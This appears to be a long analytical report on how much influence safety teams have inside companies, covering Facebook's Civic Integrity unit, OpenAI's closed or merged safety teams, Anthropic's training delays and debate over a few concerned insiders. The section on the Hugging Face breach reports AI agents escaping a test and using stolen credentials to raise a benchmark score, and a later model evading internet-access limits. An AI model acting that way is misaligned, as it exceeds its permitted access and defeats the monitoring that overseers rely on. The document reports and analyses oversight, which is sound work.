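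McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found a similar pattern in 15 interviews in Ireland and Britain. Some departments wanted another department to ensure they complied with AI rules, especially when this involved keeping records. They regarded the work as administration that distracted them from their main goals. These departments seem to have been unwilling to do the work, rather than mistaken in believing that somebody else had done it. A company could correct a false belief by telling managers what its specialists do not check, but that would not help with departments that already know and don't care.

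The survey in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* suggests that company policy matters. Respondents who reported a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of having carried out adversarial testing, such as red teaming, compared with those who did not. The paper says a policy makes the practice 14 times more likely, but odds are different from probabilities. If 5 percent of people would do such testing without a policy, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42 percent would do it with one, or roughly eight times as many.

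Even that may overstate what a policy achieves, because a careful company is more likely both to write a policy and to test its products, and because the same respondents reported on both. Only 14 percent of all respondents had done adversarial testing, while 47 percent had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can often do without approval.

To test whether a specialist team displaces product staff's own checks, a company could introduce the team to some product groups before others, in random order. It would count the staff's checks before and after the team arrived, and have outsiders look for faults in the products of groups with and without the team. A fall in the staff's checks would matter only if more faults went undetected as a result.

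### What Facebook did with its election specialists' proposals

Facebook (now Meta) had a unit of about 300 people, Civic Integrity, that worked on elections and political misinformation. Much of the public record about the unit comes from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager there. The record is unusually detailed for a technology company, but it includes only some of the proposals that integrity staff made.

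In 2020, a post by President Donald Trump about Black Lives Matter protesters alarmed dozens of the unit's employees. They proposed stricter penalties for politicians and public figures who broke Facebook's rules, such as blocking comments on their posts or making them harder to share. Facebook rejected the proposal, according to The Information's *Facebook Rejected Employee Push to Throttle Misleading Political Posts*. On 3 November, the day of the presidential election, Trump posted an unfounded claim that opponents were trying to steal it. Facebook put an advisory under the post, a milder measure than the employees had proposed, and Trump's followers shared the post 26,000 times. Nobody can say how many people would have seen the claim if Facebook had made it harder to share.

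Facebook's policy team, which dealt with governments and politicians, could hold up proposals from integrity staff. In a memo obtained by BuzzFeed News, a departing data scientist accused the team of regularly protecting powerful groups. The data scientist wrote that the team had weakened efforts to improve the quality of what users saw, and had briefly blocked a proposal to stop recommending political groups before the election. Facebook later stopped recommending them, so a record of only the first decision would wrongly count the proposal as refused. The company had delayed it, though a delay of a few weeks can matter a great deal before an election.

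*Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*, an extract from the BuzzFeed reporting, quotes a researcher who resigned in August. The researcher wrote that managers had stopped or limited well-supported proposals, often because they feared how the public and political figures would react. This general complaint does not establish why Facebook rejected the penalties for politicians. Managers may have feared Trump's supporters, but they may also have believed that a private company should not restrict what elected leaders tell voters.

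Facebook adopted 63 emergency "break glass" measures for the 2020 US presidential election, Tech Policy Press reports, 12 of which appear in a leaked memo by congressional investigators. The investigators were examining the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters tried to stop Congress from confirming the election result. Members of the investigation write in Just Security that Facebook carried out many of the measures effectively before the election, but that problems arose afterwards as false claims about the result spread. By mid-December Facebook had withdrawn many of its safeguards, according to Fortune (2021), although its election war room stayed open until after the new president took office.

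### Why Facebook broke up the unit

In early December 2020, while Trump was still disputing the election result, Facebook split up its Civic Integrity unit. According to internal memos described in The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, the unit's staff would join teams in a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under vice-president Guy Rosen. The unit's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for another role.

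Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that the decision felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. It convinced her that Facebook needed outside help with its problems. Rosen told TIME that the company had not disbanded the unit, and Facebook told VICE the same. The disagreement is partly about wording, because most of the staff apparently still worked on integrity, but they no longer formed a separate unit with its own head.

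The public evidence does not show why Facebook did this. The company could have sent the same memos whether it wanted to use its election experts on other problems or to break up a troublesome team. It would help to know how many former members still worked on elections a year later, and whether managers accepted more or fewer of their proposals. Spreading specialists across a company can widen their coverage, but it can also leave each of them alone among colleagues with different priorities, the opposite of the clustering McDonnell found in Ghana's effective offices.

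Rosen defended the company's record in Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021). Rosen wrote that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and that Facebook had helped over 4.5 million Americans register to vote. These figures describe the company's effort but don't show how often managers followed specialists' advice. Rosen also wrote that Facebook expected a disputed result and planned to continue its work until the January inauguration. This makes Facebook's withdrawal of safeguards in December harder to explain, unless the company judged that they were no longer needed or were restricting too many harmless posts.

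Michigan Public (2021) reports that Facebook also said that after the attack it removed posts containing "stop the steal" and suspended Trump. The company could evidently take strong action against a president once the danger was obvious. The unit's staff had asked for milder restrictions months earlier, when they could only predict the harm.

The unit's break-up and the withdrawal of safeguards happened within weeks of each other, but one may not have caused the other. Senior managers may have decided on both because they thought the emergency was over. The documents also do not show that keeping the unit together would have prevented the attack, since the organisers could use other websites too.

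Meta closed another specialist team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022 while cutting costs. Taylor (2022) reports that the team had looked for ethical problems in Meta's products, and that the company's share price and profits were falling. A company can close such a team to save money, even if the team has not lost a dispute over its work.

### Working out uptake from interviews and leaks

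A leaked memo can show that specialists warned their managers on a certain date and that the managers refused to act. If the memo predates the harm, hindsight cannot have shaped it. Interviews can add what people left out of the memo, such as a boss's hint that the specialists should lose the dispute. Memos and interviews are often enough to show that a company ignored a particular warning, but not to estimate how frequently it does so.

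Suppose a team makes 100 proposals and its company adopts 70. Employees angry about the refusals leak ten of the other 30, and nobody leaks the adopted ones. The public then sees only refused proposals, although the company adopted most of what the team proposed. Companies can create the opposite impression by announcing the proposals they adopt and keeping the others secret.

Surveys can mislead in a similar way. Costanza-Chock and colleagues, whose work Ali and colleagues cite, found that 80 percent of the algorithm auditors they surveyed had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure counts an auditor who had one of 50 recommendations rejected the same as one who had all 50 rejected. The survey shows that auditors commonly have recommendations rejected, but the share of recommendations implemented could still be high or low.

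People who have lost an argument have a reason to describe their managers' motives unfairly, and are more likely than satisfied colleagues to resign and write about it. They may also be the only people free to say what happened. Researchers can partly correct for this bias by asking the managers for their reasons and comparing both accounts with messages written at the time. Better still, they can start with a complete list of the team's findings and follow up a random sample, so that forgotten findings can be included.

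Even a complete list would not show what the company would have done without the team. Managers may accept a recommendation they had already planned to follow, which would raise uptake without improving the decision. They may also reject a proposal and use it later. According to Just Security, staff at Twitter concluded that a manager had held back tougher rules on violent speech to avoid a controversial crackdown on right-wing users. During the attack on the Capitol, staff used parts of those rules to decide which violent posts to remove.

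## The public record of safety teams in AI companies

Journalists follow the safety staff of AI companies closely, and people who leave often explain why in public. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about who led each team and when it closed, but much less about what the teams found or which decisions changed as a result. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly and whose former staff have often spoken out.

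### Who can stop a release

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the second edition, from April 2025, a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "high" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" threshold also needs them during development. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior executives, who decide. A board committee can overrule them.

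Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the leaders of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says balance continuity with fresh views. Short terms make it harder for a chair to grow too close to product managers, but they also leave less time to gain the standing needed to oppose an executive. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A rival's decision could therefore remove a threshold that specialists rely on to block a release.

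Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Under the policy's 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it is ahead of the field and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety evidence before the company releases a model that has crossed a danger threshold. The company's own governance bodies judge whether the evidence is good enough.

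All three companies therefore keep the final decision to themselves, and the executives involved usually answer for commercial results too. A published threshold can still help specialists, because an executive who ignores it has more to explain. Having to explain is the kind of loss that deters some reversals in Aghion and Tirole's model, but the loss is small if nobody outside the company learns that an AI model crossed the threshold.

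### Three OpenAI teams that closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's capacity had quadrupled, the team's share would have fallen from 20 to 5 percent without OpenAI breaking its promise.

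The team published its first results that December, on a method that might help people supervise machines more capable than themselves. By then it was already losing its patron, Sutskever, who had joined the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report Leike's complaint that products had taken priority over safety. Leike also said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account is first-hand evidence, but outsiders would need the company's usage records to tell how far OpenAI fell short of its promise.

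Other safety researchers left too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained at the company. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo thought people were giving up one by one, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. But he had left in April, four months before giving the estimate, and could not speak for everyone who resigned. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

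Altman later gave a different reason for the departures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the *New Yorker* that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. The remark suggests that researchers doing such work could not count on the chief executive's support once Sutskever had gone, though it does not show that Altman rejected any particular finding.

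Superalignment was a research team with no known power over releases, so a search for launches it blocked would miss most of what it could have achieved. Goldman notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways of controlling current models, such as keeping them from writing malware. Product teams can adopt such methods, and this spillover can continue after a safety team closes.

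AGI Readiness, the next team to close, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The team's effect is especially hard to trace because advice on such a broad question may influence many decisions slightly. No public document links the team to a changed release.

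The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. The team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It did not test models, so its closure is weak evidence of how well OpenAI checks them. Counting closed teams can therefore mislead, because it gives this team the same weight as one that assessed catastrophic risks.

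### Safety under research and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen, saying that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

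The memo documents who reports to whom, but how this affects safety decisions has to be inferred. A vice-president responsible for both research and safety can order researchers to fix a fault, whereas the head of a separate safety department could only ask them to. But the vice-president also has to weigh safety objections against research goals, and may settle the conflict before anyone more senior hears of it.

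The dispute over the Preparedness team came a few weeks later. OpenAI had set up the team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024 the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare project. OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

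The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took charge of these areas, and they disagree largely about whether a team still exists. Facebook and its critics had a similar disagreement over Civic Integrity. OpenAI had already spread the work across teams by April 2025, so the change in 2026 may have been smaller than it appeared from the headlines. Scandinaro stayed at the company but moved to the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

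Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" under the new arrangement. TNW gives a practical argument for integration: warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, because its members work far from the engineers who could act on them. The English trial, in which the stroke unit did better than the visiting team, gives this argument some support.

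But the stroke specialists also ran their own ward. A biosecurity specialist placed in a team that builds models may work for a manager whose main goal is to finish the next model. Integration should therefore help most with faults that developers are glad to fix once someone points them out. It is more likely to fail when the fix is to delay the launch. A company could try to get the benefits of both integration and independence by placing specialists in product teams while a separate safety department decides their pay and promotion.

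### The Hugging Face breach and the slowdown that followed

The reorganisation took place around the time of OpenAI's most serious known safety failure. In July 2026 the company revealed that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). TNW reports that the breakout went unnoticed for months.

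OpenAI later admitted gaps in its monitoring, which suggests that the monitoring covered too little. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause shows the company could stop work quickly, but it followed an attack on another company, so it is not evidence that managers listened to warnings beforehand.

OpenAI's decision in early August to slow the development of its next model is better evidence for the framework. The company had found that the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical threshold, and it responded as the framework requires, before anyone had reported harm from the model. But OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, and the Preparedness team had already gone if the Financial Times was right about the timing. Executives who had just dealt with the Hugging Face breach might also have slowed development without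 a written threshold.

Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a report in Hebrew, describes a second, later failure, in which a model in training got round limits on its internet access. This time the monitoring system alerted staff, but it did not automatically shut the model down, which it was also supposed to do.

The table sets out what is publicly known about OpenAI's teams.

| Team | Leadership and resources | Power over releases | Decision linked to its work |
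|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Led by the chief scientist and the head of alignment; promised a fifth of existing computing power | None known | None known |
| AGI Readiness, closed 2024 | Led by a senior adviser | Advice only | None known |
| Mission Alignment, 2024–26 | Seven staff | None known | None known |
| Preparedness, from 2023, current status disputed | At least three heads in under three years | Assessed risks; executives decided | August 2026 slowdown followed the framework, but the team's part is unknown |
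| Safety Systems, under research since July 2026 | Led by Saachi Jain, within a group run by the vice-president of research and safety | Can raise concerns; executives decide | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' concerns |

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest entry in the last column. It came about two months after the company put safety under research, so at least one objection succeeded under the new reporting line. The new structure may still have weakened other objections that never became public.

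### Three researchers dismissed

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October they published a letter warning that the way people had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members and three oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group.

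Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face breach. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said managers had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason for the firing was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being criticised for too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

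OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the letter that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company gave no further details about what the three researchers had done.

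The public evidence fits either account of the dismissals. All three researchers had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak's earlier remark about being very happy to be allowed to criticise the company. OpenAI had evidently tolerated this criticism for some time, so criticism alone is less likely to have led to the dismissals. But the company dismissed three people at once who were central to the Hugging Face investigation, the push for monitoring and a campaign to slow AI development, and it has kept the evidence against them private.

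OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, belonged to the Superalignment team, and the other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Two cases with so little public detail do not establish a pattern. A better test would compare their treatment with that of staff who shared similar information with a customer or a supplier. If OpenAI only warned those staff but dismissed the safety researchers, the researchers' account would be more convincing. An independent investigator would need the company's files to make this comparison.

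The three dismissals at OpenAI could weaken oversight even if they were justified. Outside evaluators depend on insiders to tell them which systems to examine. If employees don't know exactly what their dismissed colleagues did wrong, cautious ones may say less than the rules allow. Similarly, some concerns at Boeing never reached the regulator. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without revealing anything about the dismissals.

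### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson had overseen the reports on 12 major launches and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He considered this too dangerous for systems that can act on their own, because it accepts that some failures will happen.

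In a National Public Radio interview, carried by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson compared AI companies with airlines, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. Robinson said AI companies had not yet built that kind of redundancy. The monitor that raised an alarm but failed to shut a model down is a good example, because nothing else stopped the model automatically.

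Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company did both in the summer and autumn of 2026, so the reply is accurate. But it does not address Robinson's point about the usual level of care, because a company can stop in an emergency and still do too little checking the rest of the time.

Robinson oversaw reports on a dozen launches, which is unusually wide coverage. But a company can publish a thorough safety report on schedule without changing the model in response. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought the company's speed made it almost impossible to change its approach from inside. Robinson's position gives that judgement weight, although colleagues who stayed may have judged their chances differently.

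Safety staff may have gained an ally on the board. Globes reports that Paul Christiano, who has warned that rapid advances could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control, recently became a director. Directors can question executives in ways employees cannot, but they rely on employees or managers to tell them what has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's delays and departures

Anthropic has presented itself as more cautious than its competitors, but some of its safety staff have also left unhappy. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Sharma's letter on how hard it had been "to truly let our values govern our actions", and Tech Brew (2026) adds that Sharma described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving, so the letter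 is evidence of discontent but not of any decision that went against the team. According to Globes' summary of Robinson's essay, Anthropic also admitted that it had accidentally disabled some of its safeguards through wrong settings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began calling for slower development in September 2026. By then, the company had announced temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that companies needed predictable and verifiable rules instead of one-off decisions to slow down. He also wanted them to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

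In November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic also held back some releases because its protection against misuse was too weak, and moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. For two weeks after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it to develop more capable ones.

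Outsiders will struggle to verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, which makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. It had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to prevent theft, because the weights are among its most valuable property.

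An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. A four-month delay is significant because the leading AI companies are often only months apart. However, the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

### How much a six-week delay postpones

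In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Much of the progress continues because research goes on while the main training run waits. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

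The two-week waiting period could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a two-week wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Their result is not independent support for Lifland's, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's model and an error in how it represents research progress would affect both.

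The training delay may still have been useful despite these estimates. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve security and alignment, so the most relevant evidence would be what its staff fixed in those six weeks. Repairing a serious weakness in a week could prevent more harm than waiting a year without repairing it. If security and alignment are no better in January, the delay will have achieved little beyond the few days Lifland estimates.

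Independent evaluators might be able to check this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says that evaluators with access like an employee's have begun work at the company. In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but says that AI companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without full access, outsiders depend mainly on Anthropic's own risk reports. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's concession that, in those reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

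### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have had fewer public disputes with their employer than OpenAI's. This may be because managers listen to them, because they disagree privately, or because they have less to object to. The company's published safety framework doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company can follow its review procedure and still approve every model. Google has also been slow to give outsiders the information they would need to judge. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Until the report came out, outsiders couldn't check whether the evidence had been ready when Google decided to release the model.

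The record is even thinner for Meta and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceXAI. Calcalist mentions reports that a Meta model had behaved like the models that attacked Hugging Face, but this does not show whether Meta's safety staff had warned of the danger. Entrepreneur includes xAI among the companies that prominent researchers left in early 2026, but does not link those departures to a safety decision that managers overruled. Tom's Hardware reports that both companies later joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia in a White House document promising to police themselves. Outsiders can hold the companies to that promise, but it does not show that specialists inside any of them have gained the power to stop a release.

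### Why a chief executive's delay is weak evidence of a team's influence

In the paragraph announcing its training delay, Anthropic writes that "we" decided to require a higher standard, without identifying a safety team that proposed the delay or saying whether anyone opposed it. Several histories could have led to the same announcement. Amodei has worked on AI risks since at least 2016 and might have ordered the delay without advice. Safety staff might equally have persuaded Amodei over several years, or asked for a six-month delay and received six weeks.

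Even a record of accepted recommendations could mislead. Suppose a company's chief executive has privately decided to delay four launches. The safety team, unaware of this, recommends delaying the same four and two others. The company delays only the four. It has accepted two-thirds of the team's recommendations, but it would have made the same decisions without a safety team.

Researchers could also mistake a powerful safety team for a weak one. Developers who expect the team to stop a faulty model may repair it before the review. The team might then go for years without ordering a delay, while a weaker team spends its time arguing about faults that nobody corrected. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to look at how models changed before review as well as what happened afterwards.

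The most convincing evidence would be a dated recommendation that went against the chief executive's existing plan and changed it. A delay that survived a change of chief executive would also help, by showing that the decision did not depend on one person's views. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the first kind, but the public does not know what its researchers recommended or how close executives already were to delaying the model. Evaluators inside the companies could record each planned release date and each recommendation before executives decide. Once the model is out, they could publish a comparison of these records with the executives' decisions.

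## The argument over a few concerned employees in a careless AI company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules that their safety staff can appeal to. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, imagines a company that is in a rush, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees fear that its AI systems will act against its intentions and cause a catastrophe. Shlegeris argues that these ten could still reduce the danger substantially if they were thoughtful about it.

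### What the ten could do

Shlegeris describes companies with different levels of caution. The most cautious would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, but he doubts that competition will allow this. A more realistic company might mean well but be in a great hurry. The ten concerned employees work at a less careful company than that, which occasionally talks about AI risk but does little about it. Shlegeris finds this plausible because the leading company may be careless, or because several companies may have powerful AI and at least one of them will probably be careless.

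The ten employees have little influence, so they need to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures have to be cheap, and they can't make anyone else's work harder, or the company would reverse them. Like many startups, the company lets staff do what they think needs doing, so the team can build something complicated as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with it.

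Shlegeris suggests that the ten could collect evidence to persuade the company to take the danger more seriously, introduce safeguards against escape and other serious harm, or try to develop an AI system that people could trust with further decisions. Many more people outside the company would share their worries and could do research for the ten to apply. If a careless company were in the lead, a more responsible rival might do more good by developing safety methods for the leader to use than by making its own products safer.

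The company could obstruct the search for evidence. One commenter on the essay warned that the company might ban such research or stop the team from publishing it. In a similar case, managers ordered a stop to the attacks by the Chinese red team that paused a weather system's sensors.

### Whether useful work can leave colleagues alone

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the essay's comments that almost anything useful affects other people's work. Even finding out what a system does, he said, means bothering the people who run it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed, arguing that engineers often get a system just about working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

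Shlegeris thought Shah was relying too much on experience at Google, where production systems are unusually complicated. He expected the ten employees to work mostly on AI the company used internally. Shah accepted that the team could probably review records of internal use afterwards without disturbing many people, especially if it also produced analysis the company wanted. But such a review can only find harm that has already begun, and someone still has to act on the findings.

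The hospital trials give Shlegeris some support. The English stroke unit did better than the visiting team, and a team that runs its own safeguards is like the unit in that it does not depend on colleagues to carry out its advice. But the stroke specialists were also in charge of their patients, whereas other people would train and release the AI systems that worried the ten employees. In Ghana, officials trained alone made small improvements that threatened nobody. An AI company might likewise welcome better records of what its systems do, but refuse to delay a launch because of something in them.

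The ten employees cannot ask to check a project they have never heard of, and information may be harder to get than Shlegeris assumed. Another commenter suggested that a company might deliberately keep its departments apart, stop hiring people who worry about AI, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. Shah thought that employees would miss information even without such a plan, because it flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. Earlier cases support Shah. The technology director who had never consulted the company's fairness team was not hiding anything from it, and NASA's Linda Ham said she had not known that the engineers assessing Columbia's damage wanted pictures.

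### Three estimates of the team's computing power

In a company with 1,000 researchers, a team of ten might expect about 1 percent of the computing power, its proportional share. Shlegeris assumed it would get 3 percent. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt had argued for the higher figure because many of the team's requests would seem reasonable even to people who did not share its fears. For example, a company might want to monitor internal use of its AI for its own reasons.

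Shah started from the same 1 percent but reduced it to 0.3 percent. He argued that the ten employees would not need much computing power, and that the company would probably value their work less than other research, since otherwise somebody would already be doing it. He would allow a well-chosen group about 1 percent.

Hatfield-Dodds thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so 3 percent of the company's total would exceed that amount once capacity had grown about sevenfold. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said even it sometimes struggled to get computing power, so 3 percent looks optimistic for ten people without a patron.

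A team's computing budget limits how much activity it can monitor. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. At that ratio, a team that spent 3 percent of its company's computing power on monitoring could cover activity that used 15 percent. With 1 percent it could cover 5 percent, and with 0.3 percent it could cover 1.5 percent.

If the faults were spread evenly across the company's computing, and the team found and corrected 80 percent of those in the activity it monitored, it would remove 12 percent of the faults other staff had missed with the largest budget and about 1 percent with the smallest. Shah still thought a team could do useful safety work with a budget of 0.3 percent. The team could achieve much more if most of the danger came from a few projects and it knew which ones.

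Displacement should matter less at a careless company, because colleagues have little checking to give up. If they catch two of every 20 faults, 18 escape. With the largest budget, the team would reduce this to about 16 if colleagues kept checking, and to fewer than 18 even if they stopped. With the smallest budget, almost 20 would escape if colleagues stopped. On these assumptions, ten people are better than none if they have enough resources, but a poorly funded team could let more faults through.

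### Ten well-chosen people or any ten

Shah thought that ten randomly selected safety researchers would probably not accomplish much, but that a very well-selected group might. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than such researchers usually have. The effective agencies in Nigeria and Ghana also needed people who could win allies and deal with outside demands.

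There may be few suitable people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A careless company may also dismiss or wear down the people most willing to object, in which case the ten left after a few years may be the ones least likely to use any influence they have.

### How the plan changes with the company's willingness

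Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about relying on a few insiders. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), he writes that he now puts relatively more weight on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He still thinks a few employees could be important in reducing risk through measures that require little sacrifice from the company. But he worries that thinking about what a company would readily accept distracted him from how to change its behaviour.

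The best strategy for concerned employees depends on why their company would adopt safety measures. One company may share its safety staff's beliefs but feel forced to hurry because a worse competitor is close behind. It will choose the measures that reduce the most danger for their cost, so its specialists can help by finding better and cheaper ones. Another company may care less than its specialists do but be willing to make some concessions to them. Those specialists can also choose the most effective measures, and they gain from anything that makes the company willing to concede more.

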